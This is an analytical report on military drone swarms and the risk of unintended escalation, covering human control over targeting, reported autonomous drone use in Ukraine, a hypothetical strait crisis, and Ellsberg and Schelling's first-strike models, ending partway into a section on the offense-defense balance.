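# Drone swarms and unintended escalation: how to judge the risk

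## Drone swarms and the kinds of escalation

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another to carry out a common task. By 2021 at least eleven states had announced military research programmes on swarms, according to *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025). Swarms are attractive because many small aircraft acting together can search a wide area, or overwhelm an air defence that would stop a few large ones. But they could also start or widen fighting that neither government wanted, because software makes decisions in flight that a person used to make, events move quickly, and a rival watching on radar has to guess what the swarm is for. The seriousness of this danger depends on the particular swarm and on who faces it.

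### Swarms and massed attacks

There is no agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposed a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a shared goal. Experts also disagree about the minimum number of robots, with some accepting two and others requiring at least forty.

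Many attacks called swarms are massed drone attacks, in which many drones are launched together but do not coordinate with one another in flight. Russia's raids on Ukraine are the standard example. Russian forces launch hundreds of Shahed-type drones (one-way aircraft that fly to a target and explode) along with decoys, varying their routes and heights to overwhelm the defenders' radars and use up their interceptors. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis from a Ukrainian military news outlet, classes these raids as large salvos. Each drone generally follows an assigned route, and no public evidence shows Shaheds reassigning targets among themselves after losses. The article also describes a middle case, in which planners synchronise the drones' flights before launch but the drones do not communicate with one another.

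Light shows cause the same confusion, even among specialists. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a paper for a US Air Force research centre, cites the display at the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of complex swarm behaviour. But the display appears to have been choreographed, since Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that an external computer commanded all 1,218 drones and that the drones themselves made no decisions.

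Kallenborn draws a sharp general distinction between swarms and massed drones, and gives practical reasons for it. People can direct only so many drones at once, which limits a massed attack more than a swarm. An enemy can disrupt a swarm by breaking the links between its drones, which massed drones don't have. Swarms are also harder to build, particularly for armed groups without a state behind them.

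Swarms also differ from massed attacks on pre-set routes in how they can cause escalation. In a massed attack, people choose the targets before launch, so a strike on the wrong place usually results from a planner's mistake or a navigation fault. A swarm can also make a wrong decision in flight that no person chose. The defender may be unable to tell which kind of attack is coming. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli concede that the two are hard to tell apart without knowledge of the algorithms behind them.

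### How a swarm coordinates

Swarm coordination starts with local rules. Each drone runs its own copy of the software and responds to what it senses nearby and to what its neighbours report. The evidence strongly suggests that birds in a flock do much the same, each reacting only to the birds close by, even though the flock looks as if somebody were steering it.

The drones also need shared information, which they usually exchange by radio. An enemy can jam or imitate those signals. Drones can instead coordinate without transmitting, by watching their neighbors as fish in a school do.

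The drones then divide up the tasks. In some designs, one drone leads and assigns them. In others, the drones vote or hold a kind of auction, in which each drone computes how well placed it is for a task and the best placed takes it.

Suppose ten drones are searching a stretch of sea. Each follows three rules. It keeps a set distance from its neighbours, heads for the nearest patch that no drone has covered, and reports what it finds. If one drone fails, its neighbours stop receiving its reports, so its patch stays listed as uncovered and the nearest drone turns to search there. The remaining drones fill the gap although no operator ordered it and no line of the software describes the new pattern. Researchers call this emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour of the group that no single member was given. The usual natural example is an ant colony, where ants that only lay and follow scent trails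 end up on the shortest route to food.

Engineers build swarms for their emergent behaviour, but emergence also makes it hard to guarantee how a swarm will behave. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules produce the behaviour of the group. An engineer who knows every rule in the drone may still have to run the swarm to see what it does, and no set of trials covers every situation that might arise in a crisis.

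The best-known public demonstration took place in October 2016, when three US F/A-18 fighters released 103 small, unarmed Perdix drones over China Lake in California. Each weighed 290 grams and had a wingspan of 30 centimetres, according to The Engineer's *US deploys biggest ever micro drone swarm*. The US Department of Defense (2017) announced the test the following January. It reported that the drones made decisions collectively, adapted their formations in flight, and were "self-healing", meaning that they closed gaps when some dropped out. William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office responsible, said that the swarm had no leader and could adapt as drones joined or left. The source is a press release that gives no figures on failures and doesn't mention an opponent jamming or shooting, so it is good evidence that a hundred drones could coordinate, but not of how they would fare in a war.

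In the Perdix tests, planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, as they would for any aircraft. No such plans existed because the drones worked out their own paths as they flew, so the planners had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace instead. A commander who assigns a box knows roughly where the swarm may go, but not which drone will be where, or why.

### Degrees of human control

Drones' ability to coordinate is separate from their ability to decide to attack. The Perdix drones coordinated but carried no weapons, while an engineer could build a single drone that picks its own target. The useful scale for attacks is how much of the work a person still does.

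Under the tightest control, a person must approve each attack (a human "in the loop"). Under looser control, a person supervises, and the attack goes ahead unless they veto it in time ("on the loop"). Under the loosest, a person sets only the area and the type of target before launch, and the software then selects and attacks the individual targets.

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's definition, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), expressly includes supervised weapons that an operator can override. It excludes only weapons that need an operator's approval for each attack. The classification depends on the operator's role and has little to do with technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research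 Service's *Defense Primer* notes, so even a crude weapon can be autonomous. The same primer notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) criticizes writers for routinely confusing the categories.

Official statements about human control need the same care. Roper stressed in 2017 that humans would always be in the loop, but American policy did not require it. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written by the Washington think tank CSIS before the policy directive's 2023 revision, pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor contained the phrase "human in the loop". The Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves room for all three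 settings. This wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026, described in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that.

A swarm need not be an autonomous weapon. An operator can choose a target and authorise the whole swarm to attack it, leaving the drones to work out which of them is closest and carries the right load. But Kallenborn expects that a truly massive swarm would probably need autonomous targeting, because people could not keep up with it.

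### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a move from peace to war, or within a war to a higher level or wider scope of violence. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, defines it as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds depend on perception, so the two sides may not share them.

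In deliberate escalation, leaders knowingly cross a threshold because they expect to gain by it or want to send a warning. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is an example, although its drones did not work as a swarm. On 1 June 2025, after eighteen months of preparation, Ukraine used 117 small drones, already positioned deep inside Russia, to strike bomber bases thousands of kilometres from Ukrainian-held territory. Ukraine's leaders meant to widen the war's reach, whatever threshold Moscow thought the raid had crossed.

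Inadvertent escalation happens when one side deliberately does something that the other side sees as escalatory, without expecting that reaction. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used Tomahawk cruise missiles on an air-defence target simply because the weapon suited the job. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

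*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) describes a scenario that is easily adapted to drones. A state enforces a naval blockade with autonomous weapons programmed to fire on any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. It tries to warn its rival, but the warning doesn't get through. Unaware of the limit, the rival sends a patrol drone along the same route it used last week. The drone comes within the set distance, which the blockading state regards as crossing a red line, and the weapons fire on it.

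Accidental escalation results from an event nobody intended, such as a malfunction or mistaken attack. In the same blockade, the software might mistake a fishing boat for a warship, or misjudge the distance and fire on a vessel that had stayed outside the line. RAND's historical example is the night of 24 August 1940, when German bombers hit London by accident. British bombers raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. Most of the damage came from the deliberate replies to a small error, and a swarm's mistake could escalate in the same way.

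It helps to distinguish the three kinds of escalation because they need different remedies. RAND recommends deterrence against deliberate escalation, clearer statements of where the thresholds lie against inadvertent escalation, and training, rules of engagement and firm command against accidental escalation. These remedies can conflict. Keeping forces ready to retaliate immediately may deter an attack, but it also leaves less time to discover that an apparent attack was a software fault.

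Unintended escalation includes both inadvertent and accidental escalation, and history gives some reason for calm about it. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, observes that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have erupted without policymakers' authorisation. But escalation that leaders authorise can still be inadvertent. China's leaders authorised their entry into the Korean War in 1950, yet RAND counts the case as inadvertent escalation because Washington had not realised that the advance into North Korea would bring China in. The historical record is also weaker evidence about weapons that select their own targets, because it comes overwhelmingly from conflicts in which people chose them.

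### Crisis stability and a case on a strait

Crisis stability means that neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first. It weakens when a side would fare much better by attacking first than by being attacked first (a large first-strike advantage), or when a side has an incentive to fire weapons early because they may be destroyed if held back (use-or-lose pressure). RAND warns in particular about weapons that look very threatening and are hard to protect, since these invite attack. Even when neither side is aggressive, fear of a surprise attack can become a motive for launching one, as the economist Thomas Schelling argued.

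In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, face each other across a strait. Each has 300 armed drones that can operate as a swarm, stored in 10 containers of 30. In a crisis, each state has 200 drones in the air and 100 on the ground. Neither government wants a war, and neither knows how much freedom the other has given its software. These numbers are deliberately higher than in current practice. Militarnyi reports that the coordinated groups Ukraine now flies in combat range from a handful of drones to about 25.

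Before launch, one hit on a full container would destroy 30 drones, a tenth of its owner's force, so both commanders have a reason to launch early and leave fewer drones exposed on the ground. Once the drones are up, each government faces 200 armed drones flying opposite its coast and has very little time to work out what they are there to do. Launching early therefore eases A's fear of losing its drones, but it is also the step most likely to alarm B.

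Assessing the danger in the strait requires knowing what each swarm decides on its own and how much either side would gain by striking first. It also requires knowing whether losses that are easier to bear make leaders readier to use force, and where spare drones and sensors add risk instead of removing it. Other questions are how the two swarms would react to each other, how each government would interpret the other's swarm, and what wargames and simulations can show before a real crisis. The remaining questions are which limits on the swarms and which agreements between A and B would lower the risk, and how far the evidence supports them.

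## Describing what a swarm decides for itself

Two swarms that look the same on radar can leave very different decisions to their software, so any judgement about escalation has to begin with a description of the system. Calling a system "autonomous" does little to identify those decisions. Censor.NET's *Ukrainian interceptor drones are already autonomously shooting down Shaheds* describes a Ukrainian system that automates 95 per cent of an interception, from launching the drone to destroying its target. But an operator still makes the most important decision, selecting the target and giving the command, so the interceptor is not an autonomous weapon.

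A useful description covers who selects the targets, what information passes between the drones, what they do when the radio link fails, whether anyone can recall them, how long they can stay active, and what can change their behaviour after launch.

### Why each answer matters

A person can select a target by marking one vehicle on a screen, by naming a place, or by naming a category, such as fuel tanks, and leaving the software to find one. Unlike an officer who marks a vehicle, one who names a category doesn't know beforehand exactly what the drone will attack, and the government may have to answer for an attack that nobody in its forces would have ordered. The time between approval and attack also matters, because a crisis can change while the drones are flying.

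Sharing information can make a drone's mistake bigger. If one drone misidentifies a patrol boat and tells the others, thirty may attack instead of one, and the other side will find it much harder to accept that the attack was an accident. But sharing can also help stop an attack, because a drone that has lost contact with its base may still receive an order to stop relayed by a neighbouring drone.

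Drones often lose contact in war because both sides jam their links, so somebody has to decide before launch whether a drone that loses contact will fly home, circle, continue to a target a person has approved, or look for a target of its own. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that once an enemy has jammed a drone, liability depends only on the instructions people gave it before launch. Those instructions also determine whether a government can stop an attack it no longer wants.

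Recalling a swarm requires a working radio link, software that accepts the order even late in an attack, and enough fuel for the drones to return or a safe place for them to come down. A government that can recall its swarm can launch it in a crisis and still change its mind. Without recall, launching comes close to attacking, and a rival that knows this has reason to respond to the launch itself.

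A weapon's endurance limits how long an outdated order can do harm. A small battery-powered drone usually comes down within about an hour, while a naval mine can stay active for months.

After launch, a swarm's behaviour can change because of an operator's orders, messages between drones, built-in timers or what the sensors detect. An enemy can exploit the sensors. The law journal article *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) uses the example of the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar signals and dives on their source. An enemy could put a targeting radar on the roof of a school to trick a Harpy into striking first.

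New software can change all these answers between one flight and the next. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that militaries wrote their rules for hardware that changes little during its service life, whereas within a week an update or a new sensor can greatly expand what a drone does. A rival's description of a swarm can therefore become outdated even though the aircraft look the same.

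### Ukraine's coordinated groups

The evidence about fielded systems varies in quality. An ability counts as demonstrated if a public test or recovered hardware confirms it, as reported if the evidence is an account from a participant or an official, and as advertised if the evidence is a claim by a company or ministry with something to promote.

Analysts regard Ukraine's use of software from the company Swarmer as the first known routine use of swarming in combat, according to SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Typically, a reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the drones carrying bombs then decide among themselves which will strike and when. One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than a hundred times in a year. Most missions used three drones, others used as many as eight, and tests have reached 25. Early on, the drones overloaded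 their network by sending one another too much information.

Swarmer says a human operator must authorise every attack. Fink and Westlake (2026), writing as developers of such systems, describe the same arrangement in *NATO Drones*. The operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage, while the software works out which drone is best placed, given its location, load and chances of survival. SAN's account does not cover what happens if the link fails after the approval but before the strike. Fink and Westlake acknowledge that once communications begin to fail, there may be little opportunity to correct poor intelligence.

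Several sources report that the ability has been used in combat, though claims about the scale of that use are partly advertising. Fink and Westlake write that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but a supported mission is not necessarily an attack by a coordinated group.

Ukraine also uses group control to carry supplies. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (6 November 2026), an operator marks an area on a map and the system calculates routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly to the area without GPS. The operator can switch between them with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry advertises the technology as having doubled one battalion's deliveries within a month.

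The announcement doesn't describe the drones adjusting to one another, so they may not form a swarm in the strict sense. They also pose little danger of escalation, since they carry cargo and a person handles the last stage. If a group of armed drones worked the same way, a person would still decide at the point where it matters most, provided the link survived until then.

### The ten-drone test near Bakhmut

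In June 2026 the magazine *New Scientist* reported a Ukrainian test in which drones chose their targets without human involvement. Around the middle of 2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, ten quadcopters (small four-rotor drones) reportedly flew to the front line and switched to what their developer called "Terminator mode". With the communications link cut, they used onboard AI to search a set area and attack whatever they found there. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, as saying there was "no connection to the drone at all". The drones sent back no video, so nobody could watch the attack.

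The evidence is thin, because the claim comes from Kokhanovskyy alone and Kyiv has not confirmed it. The deaths are inferred from a later inspection by human-piloted drones, which found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language report (2026). It is unclear how well the quadcopters chose their targets compared with human pilots. A Ukrainian commander quoted in the same report said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions. Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the trial, so it tells us little about what Ukraine routinely deploys.

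If the account is accurate, software selected every target and nobody could recall the drones once the link was cut. Only the search area's boundary and battery life limited the attack. Small Wars Journal calls the ten drones a small swarm but doesn't describe them exchanging information, so they may have been ten autonomous weapons working separately.

Ukraine's official position is that it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, but its research is moving in that direction. In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, described cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them as the next step in the war, dev.ua reported. A Small Wars Journal (2026) article from the same month mentions a planned battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that, as advertised, would still need a person, but only for the final decision.

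### Russian drones that choose the final target

The evidence is much better for a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, describes how Ukrainian experts believe the drone worked. An operator programmed it to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As it approached, it picked the final target itself by looking for objects it had been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks.

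On Ukraine's supply flights, software manages the journey and a person takes over at the end. The Molniya's operator instead chose the destination and left the final stage to the software. Both count as partly automated, but only the supply flights let a person notice at the last moment that something is wrong.

The experts base their case on physical evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Inside the wreckage of Molniya drones, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was unencrypted, so investigators could examine the terrain images it used to navigate and the code that showed which kinds of target it would attack.

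This evidence has some weaknesses. The investigators came from a country at war with Russia. The newspaper's reporters saw two similar wrecks, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in their article. Nvidia confirmed only that the photographs showed its product. The recovered hardware therefore shows that Russia has built drones to fly without an operator, but the claim that the one that killed the civilians chose its target in its last seconds is an inference, though a well-supported one.

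The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before it reached its target. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a failed manoeuvre, with no operator in contact who could have steered the drone away. The deaths don't show that the software mistook people for propane tanks.

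The six drones were silent, so they weren't coordinating by radio. Unless they were following one another by sight, the strike was a small massed attack with autonomous weapons rather than a swarm. It also could not be recalled after launch, because a drone without an antenna cannot receive an order.

Russia has used AI-guided drones elsewhere. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that drones of another type, the V2U, attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, according to Gwara Media (2026). Beskrestnov expects Shaheds to start identifying targets with AI sooner or later. That would be a far larger change, since Russia launches Shaheds by the hundred.

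Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026, and that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator. But a drone that can navigate without satellites doesn't necessarily choose its own target, and the report doesn't establish that the drones in the Kyiv raid did both. The newsletter also cites a Ukrainian analyst, Ivan Luzghin, who believes that Russia uses daylight raids on cities to calibrate its guidance software. If so, the drones may behave differently from one raid to the next.

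### American and Chinese programmes

The Perdix test showed that drones could coordinate, but not that they could choose targets. CODE, another American programme, was run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It aimed to produce software that would let groups of drones coordinate closely even where an enemy had blocked GPS and satellite communications. Leys notes that CODE was not explicitly meant to build fully autonomous weapons, but considers its goals a short step from weapons that can fight while cut off from communications.

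SAN lists China among the countries developing swarms, along with Russia, France and South Korea, and adds that Israel reported a swarm strike in Gaza in 2021. Knowing that a programme exists does not answer any of the six questions. An analyst who knows only that China is developing swarms has no basis for assuming that a person approves each attack, or that the drones turn back when they lose contact.

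### The "Battle of New Orleans" problem

Militaries want drones that can fight without a link to their commanders because they expect an enemy to attack their communications early in a war. But an autonomous weapon that is out of contact may fight on after peace is made. Leys calls this the "Battle of New Orleans" problem. British troops attacked American forces at New Orleans on 8 January 1815, after negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty but before the news had crossed the Atlantic.

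Leys's example is a type of American naval mine that detects submarines and releases a torpedo at them. Suppose a similar weapon lies in a busy shipping lane and loses contact before a ceasefire. When an enemy warship approaches, the weapon may fire because it has not received word of the ceasefire. The attack could wreck the peace talks and destroy the other side's trust in any promise to hold fire.

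People who lose contact with their commanders can still doubt their orders. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, the Soviet submarine B-59 had been unable to reach its command for two days when American ships began dropping practice depth charges around it. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and its crew feared that war had begun. Its second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, judged that the Americans were not attacking and refused to agree to a launch. A drone instructed to attack any warship in an area will do so even if the war has ended, unless its designers have given it some way to check.

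In the strait, this could happen within an hour. Suppose fighting has already begun, and state A sends 30 of its 200 airborne drones on a 40-minute flight to attack state B's warships. Ten minutes into the flight, B's jamming cuts the link between the drones and A. At minute 15, the two governments agree to an immediate ceasefire, and A orders the drones to return. None of them receives the order, so they attack 25 minutes into the ceasefire.

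The timing doesn't have to be especially unlucky. After the link is lost at minute 10, a ceasefire agreed in the remaining 30 minutes, three-quarters of the flight, comes too late. If A's headquarters needs five minutes to turn a political decision into a recall order, the governments have to agree before minute 5. And if both states keep sending out drones during the fighting, some will probably be on their way to a target whenever a ceasefire is agreed.

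B's jamming has blocked the recall order that would have protected B's own ships. B could switch off the jammers to let the order through, but it would have to trust A not to use the restored link to direct the attack. The two sides have 25 minutes to agree on this, while B's commanders watch 30 armed drones approach.

What happens next depends on the instructions that A gave the drones before launch:

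- If a person must approve each attack, the drones cannot obtain approval after minute 10 and do not strike. B could then defeat the whole attack by jamming, so A's commanders have a military reason to avoid this setting.
- If the drones turn back when they lose contact, they are home at about minute 20, and B can see them leaving. This setting has the same military drawback.
- If a person approved particular ships before launch, the attack goes ahead, but A can tell B which ships are in danger and B can try to move or defend them.
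- If the software searches an area for anything that resembles a warship, A can warn B only about the area. If the drones can keep searching for another 20 minutes, the danger lasts until minute 60, which is 45 minutes into the ceasefire.

Jamming may also affect only part of the group. Suppose 18 drones receive the recall and turn back while the other 12 fly on and attack. A knows that the 12 did not receive the order, but B may suspect that A withdrew most of the group as cover for a smaller strike. Drones that relay orders to one another could reduce this risk, as long as the 12 can still receive signals from their neighbours.

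A would struggle to prove that it did not intend the attack. According to Small Wars Journal, weapons that operate with little or no data link may leave few operator logs or video recordings. A can show that it sent a recall order, but it may have no record of what the drones received or why they attacked. Judged by intention, this is accidental escalation, because A's government wanted no attack after the ceasefire. B's government has to decide whether to believe that while its ships are burning and A's other 170 drones are still in the air. B cannot tell how many of those drones have received word of the ceasefire.

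## Measuring the advantage of striking first

For two governments that want peace, the time before anyone has fired is more dangerous than the middle of a war, which is when A could not recall its attack. Both swarms are ready, and each side wonders whether attacking now would be better than waiting and perhaps being attacked. The answer depends on how much a side would lose by waiting too long and how likely it thinks an attack is, and swarms can affect both.

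### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked how two sides that both prefer peace could end up fighting. He later included the analysis in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition), where it opens with the example of a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would like the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder can work this out, which gives him a reason to shoot first, and the burglar can work that out too.

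The two men may shoot even if neither is aggressive, as long as shooting first gives an advantage and each is unsure what the other will do. Schelling noted that two business partners face the same problem if each could run off with the firm's money and suspects the other of considering it.

### A threshold for striking first

In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), the economist Daniel Ellsberg reduced the decision whether to launch a nuclear first strike to a few quantities that a government could at least try to estimate. A simplified version of his scheme measures each outcome as a loss compared with peace. Striking first brings a loss of *a*, whether or not the rival was about to attack, because it starts a war. Waiting brings no loss if the rival does not attack and a loss of *b* if it does.

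If a government puts the chance of an attack at *p*, waiting costs it *p* × *b* on average. Striking first is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *b* > *a*, which means when *p* > *a*/*b*.

Ellsberg called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose that state A would lose 60 if it struck first and 100 if it were struck first. The threshold is 60/100, or 0.6, so A should hold back unless it thinks the chance of an attack is above 60 per cent. If A's forces become much easier to destroy on the ground, so that it would lose 240 if struck first, the threshold falls to 60/240, or 0.25. A government that sees only a 30 per cent chance of an attack would now do better to start the war itself, even though its intentions and its opinion of B have not changed.

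Nobody can measure *a* and *b* in a real crisis, because they would have to combine lives, territory, weapons and the leaders' political futures. The rule also assumes that leaders compare average losses, but real leaders may refuse to start a war at almost any odds. Ellsberg claimed only that such a scheme helps people ask useful questions. Its practical use is to show whether a new weapon or base raises or lowers the threshold.

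Ellsberg's example was a proposal to put unprotected, slow-to-launch American missiles in Europe. They would have added little to American retaliation, despite looking like a stronger deterrent, because a surprise Soviet attack could have destroyed most of them. But they would have done great damage if the United States had fired first. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more to lose by waiting, and the United States more to gain by striking, which would have lowered both countries' thresholds for attacking first. Armed drones in a few unprotected containers near a coast have the same defect. Ellsberg preferred weapons that an enemy could not easily destroy, such as missiles on submarines or in hardened shelters, because they make waiting safer without making a first strike much more effective.

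### When fear feeds on itself

Schelling tried to model two governments that frighten each other more and more until one of them attacks. He found that this did not happen when the players calculated coolly.

In his model, each side has a fixed chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, misjudgement or a mistake, and both sides know these chances. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking by mistake, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both choose peace. If the chance is 80 per cent, choosing peace is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

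With these values the tipping point is 50 per cent. Below it, each side can see that the other has no good reason to strike, so worrying about the other's fear adds nothing to the original risk. If the chance rises above 50 per cent for even one side, the other will attack to protect itself, the first side can foresee this, and the risk of war jumps straight to certainty.

Fear does build up gradually under either of two other assumptions. The first is that people shoot out of nervousness. The burglar's fright makes him more likely to fire, the householder sees this and becomes more frightened, and the danger grows as each reacts to the other. The second is that governments rationally adjust how sensitive their warning systems are. A system that reacts to weaker evidence is less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to mistake a seagull for a bomber. A government that becomes more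 worried will accept more false alarms. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to make its own system more sensitive too.

The risk depends heavily on the strength of this reaction. Suppose, using invented figures, that A and B each start with a 5 per cent chance of attacking by mistake during the crisis, and that each responds to the other by making its warning software more sensitive. If this adds half of the rival's current chance to a side's original 5 per cent, each side's chance rises to 7.5 per cent, then 8.75, and settles at 10. If it adds nine-tenths, each side's chance settles at 50 per cent.

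With a threshold of 0.6, both governments would still wait when the chance of attack reached 50 per cent, but with a threshold of 0.25 they would have decided to attack long before then. Vulnerable forces and sensitive warning systems therefore make each other more dangerous, and a government can reduce the risk by addressing either.

Schelling concluded that a state may gain by making itself visibly worse at surprise attack, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, because an enemy that feels safe has less reason to strike. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the firm's vault, where if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

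### A first strike on the containers

The strait case shows where a first-strike advantage comes from. Suppose B's 300 drones are all still in their 10 containers when A attacks with 100 drones. B's defences stop 60. The other 40 spread evenly, four to a container, and each has a 0.2 chance of destroying the container it attacks.

A container survives only if all four drones fail, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. The probability that it is destroyed is about 0.59, so B loses on average 5.9 containers of 30 drones each, or 177 drones. Both sides began with 300 drones. A has used 100 and has 200 left, while B has an average of 123 left.

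Now suppose that B stores each drone separately, far enough apart that one explosion cannot destroy two. The same 40 attackers get through, each again with a 0.2 chance of success, but a success now destroys only one drone. B loses 8 drones and keeps 292, while A is down to 200, so the attack leaves A much weaker than B.

B could also choose something in between:

| How B stores its 300 drones | Average loss | B's remaining drones | A's remaining drones |
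|---|---|---|---|
| 10 containers of 30 | 177 | 123 | 200 |
| 30 containers of 10 | 76 | 224 | 200 |
| 60 containers of 5 | 40 | 260 | 200 |
| 300 single drones | 8 | 292 | 200 |

B gets most of the benefit by moving from 10 containers to 30. That is enough to make A lose more than it gains by attacking, and B can achieve it without guarding 300 separate sites.

Better defences also help. If B stopped 80 of the 100 attackers, two would reach each of the 10 containers and B would lose 108 drones on average, roughly as many as A had used. If B stopped 90, it would lose an average of 60. But B's government may not know beforehand how well its defences will work against a swarm, whereas it can be fairly sure how many drones are in a container.

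The result of a strike also depends a good deal on luck, which an average doesn't show. With the original 10 containers, A would destroy between four and eight of them about nine times in ten, or 120 to 240 drones. A cautious government in A might find this too uncertain to start a war over, while a cautious one in B would worry about losing 240.

B can also protect its drones by launching them early. With 200 in the air and the remaining 100 spread evenly over the containers, the same attack would destroy 59 on the ground instead of 177, and that difference is a measure of the use-or-lose pressure on B. But small battery-powered drones have to land within about an hour. If all 200 land together, B is as exposed as it was at the start, and A's commanders can work out when that will happen. B could land them in small groups, or it could disperse its containers in peacetime and feel less need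 to launch at all.

Dispersal gives B less to lose by waiting, so its *b* falls. A has less to gain by attacking and would face a nearly intact force afterwards, so its *a* rises. Both thresholds go up, the reverse of what Ellsberg expected from the missiles in Europe. This assumes that A attacks only the drones, but if all 300 depended on a single control post, A would attack the post instead.

The number of drones a side has matters less than the number that would survive an attack. Schelling made this point about proposals to limit missiles, where concern about surprise attack can reverse the usual preference for fewer weapons. Suppose B believes it needs 100 surviving drones to deter A. If B has 300 drones in 10 containers and A attacks with 100 drones, B can expect to keep 123. If a treaty cut both sides to 200 drones, and B kept 20 in each of its 10 containers, the same attack would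 leave B with only 82. Because that is fewer than B believes it needs, B would have more reason to fire first.

### Why swarms may tempt an attacker

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) give three reasons why autonomous weapons would strengthen the incentive for surprise attack. The weapons keep the attacker's soldiers out of danger, which lowers the political risk of using force, especially in democracies. They can also be cheap and disposable, judging by the Perdix drones. Finally, swarms are hard to defend against because many drones can attack from several directions at once and losing a few makes little difference.

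They don't claim that any of these is new in itself, and they accept that leaders don't necessarily use a weapon more readily because it is cheap. They base their argument on the combination and limit it to rivals that both have such weapons.

The three incentives differ in how much they affect the decision to strike first. Lower casualties and lower costs reduce what a state loses by attacking, but they do so whether it moves first or second. They also affect only part of *a*. If A attacks B's containers, A's main loss comes from the war that follows, and the price of 100 drones hardly matters by comparison. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether cheap and expendable drones make leaders readier to use force in general.

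Difficulty of defence, by contrast, rewards moving first. An attacker that can get through most defences gains by striking while the other side's weapons are still on the ground, so the other side has more to lose by waiting. In the strait, if the defence stops 60 attackers instead of 90, B's expected loss rises from 60 drones to 177.

Altmann and Sauer estimate that the smallest drones can carry a few hundred grams at most, too little to wreck a hardened bunker. They expect such drones to be most dangerous to political and military leaders and to sensitive equipment. This is worrying because a government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of a war has a strong reason to decide quickly.

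They also describe how a war could start unplanned, when swarms deployed close together react to false signs of attack. This could happen even if both governments had a high threshold for striking first, because nobody would have calculated that doing so would bring an advantage.

### Whether more drones favour attack or defence

Even if swarms are hard to stop today, they may become easier to stop as both sides buy more of them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when an attacker and a defender both invest more. They expect that in several kinds of conflict, the added investment will help the attacker at first and the defender later.

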